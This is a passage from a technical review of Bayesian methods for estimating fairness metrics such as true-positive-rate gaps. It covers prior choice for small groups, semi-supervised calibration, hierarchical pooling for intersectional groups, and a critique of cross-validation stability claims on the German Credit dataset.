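In the last example, the largest source of uncertainty about A's gap is the test set, which contains only 35 younger good risks. Barrainkua and colleagues found wider posteriors for the minority group with every method they plotted on German Credit and Adult. The bank can at least see from a wide posterior how little it knows. In a very small group, though, the result also depends on the prior, and the bank can narrow the posterior only with information from elsewhere.

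### How the prior pulls small groups

For a TPR, a flat prior has the same effect as two imaginary positives, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly. In a group with n actual positives:

Posterior mean = [n/(n + 2)] × measured TPR + [2/(n + 2)] × 0.5

Suppose a classifier correctly labels all three positives in a small group and all 300 in a large one. The small group's posterior is Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 0.8, and the large group's is Beta(301, 1), with a mean of 0.997. The posterior means differ by about 20 percentage points even though the classifier missed no positives in either group.

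The small group's posterior is very wide, with the middle 95% of its probability between 0.40 and 0.99. Even so, the analysis gives a misleading 98.7% probability that the large group has the higher TPR. Under the flat prior, a rate of 50% is as likely as a rate of 99%. The small group's three correct predictions do little to change that, while the large group's 300 rule out almost everything below 98%. Someone who expected the classifier to work about equally well in both groups would need a prior that links the two groups' rates.

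A uniform prior's pull toward 0.5 can also hide a gap between groups. If the classifier finds none of the three positives in the small group and 60 of the 300 in the large one, the measured true positive rates are 0 and 0.20, but the posterior means are 0.200 and 0.202.

Barrainkua and colleagues address this problem by using the same flat prior for every group, but this prior still shifts the estimates for groups of different sizes by different amounts.

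### Three priors on German Credit

In 2024, Barrainkua and colleagues repeated two comparisons on German Credit with one, one half and zero imaginary people added to each cell of the confusion matrix. The largest change was in the first comparison, where the probability that the method of Donini and colleagues was practically better than an SVM combined with Feldman and colleagues' method rose from 0.17 to 0.20. In the other comparison, no probability changed by more than 0.01.

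They conclude that the choice among common priors hardly matters. That is reasonable for German Credit, where the smaller group has about 110 good risks, but it may not hold for a group with three good risks. The table shows the posterior mean of the TPR for both cases. The German Credit values are based on the assumptions that the classifiers approve 88 of the 110 and that the fold correlation is 0.1.

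| Imaginary people per cell | 88 of 110 approved | 3 of 3 approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| ½ | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

If the prior adds half a person to each cell, the probability that the group of 300 has a higher TPR than the group of three falls from 98.7% to about 93%. If it adds none, three correct predictions are enough to make it certain that the TPR is 100%, which is absurd.

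All three priors contain very little information. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* also tried priors based on the training data. The table gives 95% intervals for the demographic-parity gap in three groups from Adult.

| Group | People | Flat prior | Weakest informed prior | Strongest informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.240 to 0.014 | −0.195 to 0.000 |
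| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.176 to 0.176 | −0.196 to 0.048 | −0.156 to 0.011 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.174 to −0.115 | −0.179 to −0.121 | −0.176 to −0.128 |

The prior makes little difference for the 210 women, but for the two girls an informed prior makes the interval less than half as wide without adding test cases. With the strongest prior, the interval ends at zero, so the test comes very close to finding a disadvantage from data on two people.

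These priors are based on the actual incomes in the training data, but the gap is in the classifier's predictions. Using these priors therefore assumes that the classifier roughly reproduces past differences between the groups, which an audit should check.

### Copying test cases

Barrainkua and colleagues tested copying test cases as a way to narrow a posterior, using five classifiers on the Adult dataset. They trained on half of the data and treated the posterior from the other half as the truth. They then drew 5% of the test cases and copied cases from this sample at random until it was as large as the full test half.

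Copying the people in the 5% sample made the posterior about as narrow as the one from the full test half, but did not reliably move it to the same place. Copying adds no new people, so the posterior still reflects any peculiarity of the sample, now with too little uncertainty.

If the bank entered each of its 35 younger good risks 20 times, the posterior standard deviation of A's TPR among them would shrink from 0.070 to 0.016, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.80. If A's true rate were 0.85, that value would still be plausible under the original posterior but practically ruled out under the one based on copies.

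Barrainkua and colleagues add that data augmentation would help if it could guarantee independent samples from the true population. But a method can't determine from the test set alone how that set differs from the population.

### Using applicants whose outcomes are unknown

A bank often has many applicants on file without knowing whether they would repay a loan. Most classifiers calculate a score for each applicant before turning it into a decision. The score is meant to be the probability that the applicant is a good risk. The classifier is calibrated if the scores match the actual proportions of good risks, so that, for example, 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 are good risks.

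A bank can use calibrated scores to estimate a classifier's TPR without knowing who repaid. Suppose the classifier approves 600 of 1,000 younger applicants and rejects 400. If the calibrated scores average 0.75 among those approved and 0.35 among those rejected, the bank can expect 450 good risks among the approved and 140 among the rejected. The estimated TPR is 450/590 = 0.763.

Raw scores are often badly calibrated, so Ji and colleagues correct them using the labelled cases, the people whose outcomes are known. They fit a separate curve for each group:

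Log-odds of being a good risk = c + a × log(s) − b × log(1 − s)

Here s is the raw score, and the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the curve leaves the scores unchanged. The method draws many sets of values for a, b and c from their posterior, corrects the unlabelled scores with each set, and calculates the gap from labelled and unlabelled cases together. The results form a posterior for the gap.

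In their 2020 experiments, this usually reduced the error a great deal. The table shows the average error in the TPR gap, in percentage points, for a small neural network with 200 labelled cases.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Plain gap | Labelled cases with flat prior | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Portuguese bank, age | 16.8 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
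| COMPAS (any crime), sex | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| German Credit, age | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The unlabelled cases came from the same test set that defined the true gap, so German Credit's small test set again makes the errors look smaller than they are.

The method also depends on the curve having the right shape. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose the true share of good risks among those rejected is 25% rather than 35%. The TPR is then 450/550 = 0.818, so the estimate is 5.5 points too low. Adding many more unlabelled applicants would narrow the posterior around the same wrong value.

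Ji and colleagues proved that the error in the expected gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. This bound holds for accuracy, but the TPR is a ratio, so its error can exceed the bound. In the example, the average calibration error over all 1,000 applicants is only 4 points.

Their own results include a case of such lasting bias. For naive Bayes on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the error in the TPR gap was 11.7 points with 40 labelled cases and still 11.5 with 200. With a flat prior and only the labelled cases, the error fell from 21.1 to 13.4 points over the same range.

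The 95% intervals were mostly reliable for the neural network, but they tended to become too narrow as the number of labelled cases increased. On Adult with race, they contained the true gap in 99.9% of samples with ten labelled cases and 92.3% with 100. For the Portuguese bank, the share fell from 99.4% to 93.7%. Ji and colleagues think the shape of the curve is probably the cause.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, propose a newer method that avoids much of this problem. They criticise the earlier approach because it can give very precise but biased results. Like the earlier approach, their method predicts the missing outcomes, but its regression includes the classifier's decision. This makes the predicted share of positives match the actual share among the labelled cases, separately for approved and rejected people in each group.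 The estimates therefore approach the true gap as the labelled sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong form. In two medical audits, the method reduced the variance by about 50% compared with using labelled cases alone, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of labelled cases.

That guarantee requires a large enough labelled sample in every group, so it offers little for a group with three positives. Both methods also assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of everyone. A lender normally learns the outcome only for people it approved, so to meet this assumption it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

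### Letting groups inform each other

Another source of information is the other groups. Many methods pull each group's estimate towards a shared value, and *MESD* (2026), which measures how stable a model's explanations are in different groups, uses a simple version:

Adjusted rate = [n/(n + λ)] × group's rate + [λ/(n + λ)] × overall rate

The user chooses λ, which sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the overall rate. The flat prior gives the same formula, with λ = 2 and 50% in place of the overall rate.

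Suppose λ is 20 and the overall TPR is 80%. If the classifier finds two of a group's five positives, the group's measured rate is 40% and its adjusted rate is 72%. If it finds 80 of 200, the measured rate is also 40%, but the adjusted rate is 44%. The adjustment reduces the 40-point gap from the overall rate to 8 points for the smaller group and to 36 points for the larger one.

This adjustment makes sense if the small group's low rate is due to chance. Among 100 groups of five positives, all with a true rate of 80%, about six would have a measured rate of 40% or less. But if the classifier really finds only 40% of the group's positives, the adjustment hides most of a serious disparity, and five positives are too few to show which explanation is right.

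Hierarchical models use the data to estimate how strong the pull should be. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, developed one for intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, such as gender and race. These groups quickly get smaller as attributes are added. In their version of the Adult dataset, the smallest group had 9,216 people with gender alone, 963 with nationality added, and five with race added too.

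Their two-level model first uses a logistic regression to predict each group's rate of positive outcomes by adding up the effects of its attributes. Each group's rate may differ from this prediction, and the model estimates how large such differences tend to be. The estimated rate for a large group can be far from the prediction if the data support this, while the estimate for a group of five mostly stays close to it.

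Unfairness here is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. With 1% of the Adult data, the hierarchical model was off by 0.34 on average, compared with 2.11 for the raw counts and 0.74 for a separate Dirichlet prior in each group. An error of 2.11 puts the ratio off by a factor of about eight, and an error of 0.34 by a factor of 1.4. With 1% of COMPAS, the errors were 0.39 for the hierarchical model, 0.54 for the raw counts and 0.49 for the separate priors. A Bayesian logistic regression that allowed no departures for individual groups did better on COMPAS, with an error of 0.21.

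The reference value in this test was the median of all the models' estimates from full-size samples, so a model scores well if its estimates from smaller samples already agree with those of the other models. Foulds and colleagues also tested the models on artificial data with a known answer. The hierarchical model and an average over several models came closest overall, but the researchers had built relationships between the groups into the data, which favours models that share information across groups.

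The posterior median of the unfairness measure was sometimes far from the true value even when the group rates were well estimated. One likely reason is that the measure is the largest ratio in each draw, which biases the result upward, much as averaging absolute gaps does.

*SureMap* (2024) supports the case for partial sharing. On Adult and a diabetes dataset, its estimates for many groups had smaller errors than those from several alternatives, including the method in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024). The improvement was greatest for groups with little data. Giving every group the same pooled estimate worked best when there was extremely little data overall, but it did poorly on small groups. The evaluation left out groups with fewer than 40 people because even the full dataset could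 not provide a reliable reference value for them. It also averaged errors, so a method could do well while smoothing away a real disparity in one group.

### Recent work on intersectional groups

There can easily be more intersectional groups than any dataset supports. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups. A dataset as large as Adult would average 19 people per group.

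Gaps between such small groups look larger partly because of chance. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) examined two published models, one predicting bleeding in people taking certain antidepressants and the other predicting strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. They found larger disparities between intersectional groups than between groups defined by one attribute. But most of these disparities were about the size expected if group membership were random.

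A large gap for a group defined by two attributes can also be the sum of each attribute's separate gap. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested how often audits wrongly flag such sums as an effect of the combination itself. They created 150 datasets in which each attribute had its own effect but no combination had an extra one. A common criterion, which flags a group if it fares worse than each of its attributes would suggest alone, wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 groups. Their own method, which compares each group with the sum of its attributes' effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 groups. It also found 84% of the extra effects they added in other datasets, compared with 32% for an improved version of the common criterion.

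The model of Foulds and colleagues also pulls estimates for small groups towards the sum of the separate effects. Suppose women and members of an ethnic minority each have a TPR 5 points below average, but women from that minority are 30 points below. With only a few such women in the data, the model's estimate of their shortfall would be much closer to 10 points. It would therefore miss the kind of disadvantage that intersectional audits look for.

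More data can reveal such an effect. Rahul and colleagues audited 13 open language models by asking them about 10,000 invented Indian people. The main test had too few cases to detect an interaction between caste and class. When the researchers created versions of the same person that differed only in these attributes, they found the interaction in 12 of the 13 models. A bank could compare approval rates in a similar way, but it couldn't measure a classifier's TPR because invented applicants have no repayment records.

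Until the bank has more real outcomes, someone has to decide whether to accept a classifier when the data are inconclusive. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist's test, which accepts a classifier as fair unless the data show that it falls below a set standard in some group, and a pessimist's test, which accepts it only if the data show that it meets the standard in every group. Suppose the standard is a TPR of 70% and the classifier finds 15 of 20 positives in the smallest group. The limits for this group's rate are 59% and 91%, so the classifier passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. With a flat prior, the probability that the group's TPR is above 70% is about 64%.

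## Whether posteriors make comparisons more stable

A researcher who runs only one cross-validation has to centre the posterior on that run's results, however unusual they are. Barrainkua and colleagues nevertheless claim that conclusions from their method are "less influenced by particular data partitions" than those from ordinary cross-validation. Their direct evidence comes from experiments published in 2024 on the German Credit dataset.

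### One partition against 10,000

For each pair of methods, Barrainkua and colleagues counted how often each of the five possible outcomes occurred in their 10,000 cross-validations, with a margin of 0.01 for both accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap. They call these frequencies the "ground truth". They then applied their method to the results of a single partition and checked how close its probabilities were to these frequencies.

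Both of their main comparisons involve fair empirical risk minimisation, the method of Donini and colleagues. The pre-processing comparison tests it against an SVM trained on data altered by Feldman and colleagues' method, and the two are about equally stable when the folds change. The post-processing comparison tests it against a linear SVM with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, and here the SVM is much less stable.

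For each comparison, they selected two of the 10,000 partitions, one typical and one misleading. On the typical partition, the difference between the methods is closest to the average difference. Among the partitions that lead to a different conclusion from the average, the misleading one has the difference furthest from the average.

The table shows the probability of the most common outcome. The full method estimates the fold correlation for each classifier and group, and the simple version sets it to 1/K.

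| | Pre-processing comparison | Post-processing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | Feldman's method more accurate, Donini's fairer | Donini's method practically better |
| Frequency in 10,000 partitions | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Typical partition, full method | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Typical partition, simple version | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Misleading partition, full method | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Misleading partition, simple version | 0.44 | 0.32 |

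On the misleading partitions, anyone reading the average scores in the usual way would have picked the wrong winner. In both comparisons, the scores made the competing method look practically better than Donini's method. This happened in only 4% of partitions in the pre-processing comparison and 2% in the post-processing one. The full method gave this outcome probabilities of 0.22 and 0.17, respectively. It still ranked the most common outcome first, but with less confidence than on the typical partitions.

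The simple version did so only in the pre-processing comparison. In the post-processing comparison, it gave the wrong method a 0.36 probability of winning and the right one 0.32. Barrainkua and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that ρ = 1/K, which suits methods about as stable as an SVM but not post-processing.

They acknowledge that the probabilities from an unusual partition may be inaccurate, and claim only that the method prevents wrong conclusions with a high degree of confidence. The results support that claim for these two partitions. But no outcome in the table reaches the 95% threshold that Benavoli and colleagues use, so a researcher who followed their rule would get a stable result but couldn't conclude from any of these posteriors which method is better.

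### How demanding the test is

The typical partitions mainly test whether the posterior has the right width. They are an easy test of where it is centred, because Barrainkua and colleagues chose them for being close to the average.

The misleading partitions are a harder test, but there is only one for each comparison. Ordinary cross-validation already gives the most common outcome in 80% and 83% of partitions. To show how much the posterior improves on this, the researchers would have to report how often the posterior ranks that outcome first across all 10,000 partitions. This would have taken little extra work, because they had already calculated posteriors from 10,000 partitions to measure how many results the 95% regions contain.

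The size of the lead on the misleading partitions also depends on the margin:

| Comparison and margin | Frequency of the most common outcome | Its probability under the full method | Probability of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing, no margin | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Pre-processing, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Pre-processing, 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Post-processing, no margin | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
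| Post-processing, 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Post-processing, 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The most common outcome ranks first in all six rows, but in the post-processing comparison without a margin it leads the second-ranked outcome by only 0.01. A researcher who saw only that posterior would have no good reason to prefer either outcome.

Barrainkua and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the 95% highest density region, which discards the most extreme draws. With all draws and a margin of 0.01, the probabilities of the most common outcome are 0.79 and 0.82 on the typical partitions and 0.58 and 0.50 on the misleading ones. Using the 95% region has little effect here, but discarding more draws makes the method look more certain. In the post-processing comparison without a margin, the probability on the typical partition is 0.72 with all draws and 0.81 with the 80% region, while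 the frequency is 0.70.

The good match on the typical partition is also questionable because the posterior seems narrower than the published procedure would make it. In the pre-processing comparison, the probability that Feldman's method is more accurate is about 0.94. The probability that it leads by more than 1 percentage point is about 0.80, and by more than 2 points about 0.58. If the difference in accuracy is roughly normally distributed, these figures imply a mean of about 2.3 percentage points and a standard deviation of about 1.5.

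However, the procedure draws each classifier's results independently. With accuracies of about 75% and an effective sample size of roughly 713, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Even if all 1,000 people counted in full, the standard deviation would be 1.9 points, and the procedure also redraws the confusion matrices, which would increase it further. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the probability of a lead of more than one point would be about 0.71. The most common outcome requires such a lead, so its probability could be at most about 0.71 and would no longer closely match the frequency of 0.80.

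One possible explanation is that the code linked the two classifiers' draws. A paired analysis would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points if the classifiers disagreed about 160 of the 1,000 people. That would differ from the analysis in the paper, though it might be better. The code is public, so other researchers could check.

### The partition that Donini and colleagues published

A published paper can also use an unusual partition, as Donini and colleagues did in 2018. On their partition, the non-linear SVM with post-processing clearly beat the linear one. This outcome occurred in only 46% of the 10,000 cross-validations, but the posterior from that partition gave it a probability of 0.78. The posterior gave 0.21 to the trade-off in which the non-linear version is more accurate but less fair, which occurred in 32% of the cross-validations.

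Barrainkua and colleagues take the 0.78 as a reason not to declare the non-linear version the winner. It is a better summary than the plain scores, which don't show any uncertainty. But a reader who took 0.78 as the chance of seeing the same winner on another partition would be badly misled. Although the posterior can widen the range of plausible results, it is centred on the observed results and can't show that they are unusual.

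On the same partition, the linear version of Donini and colleagues' method also did better than the linear SVM with post-processing. The posterior probability that it was better was 0.91, compared with a frequency of 0.83, so the posterior was again overconfident by this standard.

In their 2023 version, Barrainkua and colleagues analysed the same published scores and got very different probabilities:

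| Comparison on the published partition | Probability that the first method wins, 2023 | Probability that the second wins, 2023 | Probability that the first wins, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear against linear SVM, both with post-processing | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Linear fair empirical risk minimisation against linear SVM with post-processing | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The stricter definition of a win in the 2023 version can't explain the change. Every result that counted as a win for the linear SVM in 2023 would also count as one in 2024, so its probability of winning should have stayed at 0.32 or risen. Instead, the 2024 figures leave only about 0.01 for it, which means the posterior itself must have changed.

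The 2023 figures are also hard to reconcile with the scores. In the second comparison, the four outcomes other than a tie each had a probability of about 0.23. A posterior centred near zero would give this pattern, but the measured accuracies were 0.69 and 0.61, and the gaps were 0.05 and 0.15. The 2024 figures are more plausible, but the two versions of the method gave opposite results on the same published scores. Most changes of partition would cause less instability than that.

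### What reshuffling the same people leaves out

The comparisons so far use the frequencies over 10,000 partitions as the right answer. But every partition contains the same 1,000 people, so the frequencies show how sensitive a comparison is to the split, not which method would do better on new applicants.

A posterior about the population therefore need not match these frequencies. Suppose two methods, C and D, make different predictions for 100 of the 1,000 people, and C is correct for 55 of them and D for the other 45. C's accuracy is one percentage point higher, with a standard error of about one point, so the probability that C is more accurate in the population is roughly 84%. If reshuffling the folds moved this lead with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, C would be ahead in practically all of the 10,000 partitions. A posterior that matched this frequency would greatly overstate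 the probability that C is more accurate for new people.

The problem is clearest in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each person is a separate fold and only one partition is possible. With a deterministic training method, every outcome would have a frequency of 0 or 1. A posterior that matched these frequencies would show no uncertainty, even though the dataset would be no larger than before.

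*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates the two sources of variation and measures them for AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The table shows the results for samples of 250 cases.

| Type of cross-validation | Standard deviation over new samples and splits | Standard deviation over splits of the same sample | Share of the variance due to the split |
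|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 1.10 points | 0.42 points | 15% |
| Five-fold | 1.02 points | 0.16 points | 2.5% |
| Ten-fold | 1.01 points | 0.10 points | 1% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 points | 0 | 0% |

With ten folds, a researcher who reshuffled the same sample thousands of times would see only about 1% of the variance.

Reshuffling the same sample more times doesn't reveal the rest of the variance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) considers training a model K times on one fixed split. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, averaging the runs reduces the variance no more than having 1/ρ times as many test cases would, however large K is. The same limit applies to reshuffled folds. If the split accounts for 1% of the variance, scores from two partitions of the same sample have a correlation of 0.99 over repeated samples, so averaging 10,000 partitions reduces the variance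 no more than 1.01 independent samples would.

The 1% figure does not carry over directly to German Credit. In the pre-processing comparison, the published frequencies imply that reshuffling alone gave the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of about one point, and post-processing is even less stable. The split matters much more for methods like these than it did for AUC, and sampling other people would add further variation.

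Barrainkua and colleagues make a similar point about copied test cases but don't apply it to their own reference frequencies.

The frequencies are useful for a narrower question. Many papers compare methods on German Credit itself, and their readers may want to know whether another research group would get the same winner from the same file. 10,000 partitions are a suitable reference for that, but a bank choosing a method for next year's applicants needs a different one.

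### Tests against a known answer

A better test would use a large dataset as a stand-in for the population. A researcher could repeatedly draw 1,000 people from Adult, run one cross-validation on each sample and calculate the posterior. The researcher could then use the more than 47,000 people left out to measure how the two methods really compare. If the posteriors are reliable, outcomes they give a probability of 80% should occur about 80% of the time.

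When a large dataset isn't available, researchers can resample people instead. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes how to do this for repeated cross-validation. Predictions for the same person are correlated across repeats because some people are easier to classify than others, so each bootstrap sample includes either all of a person's predictions or none.

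In 2020, Ji and colleagues checked their posterior intervals against larger test sets, but for one finished classifier at a time. The closest recent test of comparisons is *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which examines whether auditors can tell how the gap between groups changes when a developer updates a model. It uses settings in which the true change is known and runs 2,000 audits in each.

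In one setting, the true change was 5 percentage points. One type of bootstrap interval contained this value in only 69% of audits, far below the intended rate, yet led to the correct conclusion in 90%. A shorter version contained it in 59% but led to the correct conclusion in 94%. A method can lead to the correct conclusion most of the time even though its intervals are much too narrow or in the wrong place. The German Credit results call for caution because the main success on the misleading partitions was ranking the right outcome first.

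In another setting, two different models both had a true gap of zero. Intervals based on a Dirichlet distribution were inconclusive in every audit, so they raised no false alarms but also never established that the change was smaller than the 0.5-point margin. Another method falsely reported an increase in 81 audits. The study did not test Barrainkua and colleagues' cross-validation procedure.

### Other datasets and later uses

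The evidence for greater stability rests on one small dataset, German Credit, and two main pairs of methods. Barrainkua and colleagues added the demographic-parity gap as a third metric, again with good results on the typical partitions. Their full method estimated a 0.77 probability that Donini and colleagues' method beats the linear SVM with post-processing, compared with a frequency of 0.78. But this test used the same people and the same pairs of methods. Barrainkua and colleagues also used German Credit to choose their preferred estimate of the fold correlation, so they did not test that choice on separate data.

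Results on German Credit depend unusually heavily on the split. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a standard classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over 20 random splits of German Credit, compared with 0.2 points on Adult. Barrainkua and colleagues' comparisons on Adult used the dataset's predefined split and had no reference frequencies, so they don't show whether the posterior made the conclusions more stable.

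*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* provides some independent evidence that posteriors add stability, because its verdicts were steadier for some groups. However, the study tested one classifier at a time and also re-split the same datasets.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the German Credit experiments or a test of the full method on people outside the original dataset. Later papers cite the method more often than they use it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* cites it in a discussion of confidence intervals, but calls it "FairlyUncertain", which is the name of a benchmark. *B-Fair* cites it as an argument for evaluating fairness under model uncertainty, although Barrainkua and colleagues explicitly distinguish uncertainty about the metrics, which they study, from uncertainty about the model. In September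 2026, Panero and colleagues wrote that researchers still rarely quantify uncertainty when they select and estimate fair models.

The extensions Barrainkua and colleagues list for future work include using unlabelled cases to reduce the uncertainty in small samples, and studying test data in which people's sensitive attributes are wrong or missing. Such data are common in practice, because the law may prevent an organisation from recording sensitive attributes, or people may choose not to disclose them.
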